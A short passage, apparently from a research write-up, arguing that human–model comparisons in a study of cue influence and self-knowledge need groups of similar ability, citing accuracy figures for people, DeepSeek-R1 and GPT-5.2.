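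The task should also be about equally hard for people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, people answered 71% of the problems correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. A cue can more easily sway someone who doesn't know the answer, so a difference in ability could be mistaken for a difference in self-knowledge. For the same reason, a study of models that give medical advice should compare them with doctors rather than with people recruited through an online survey.
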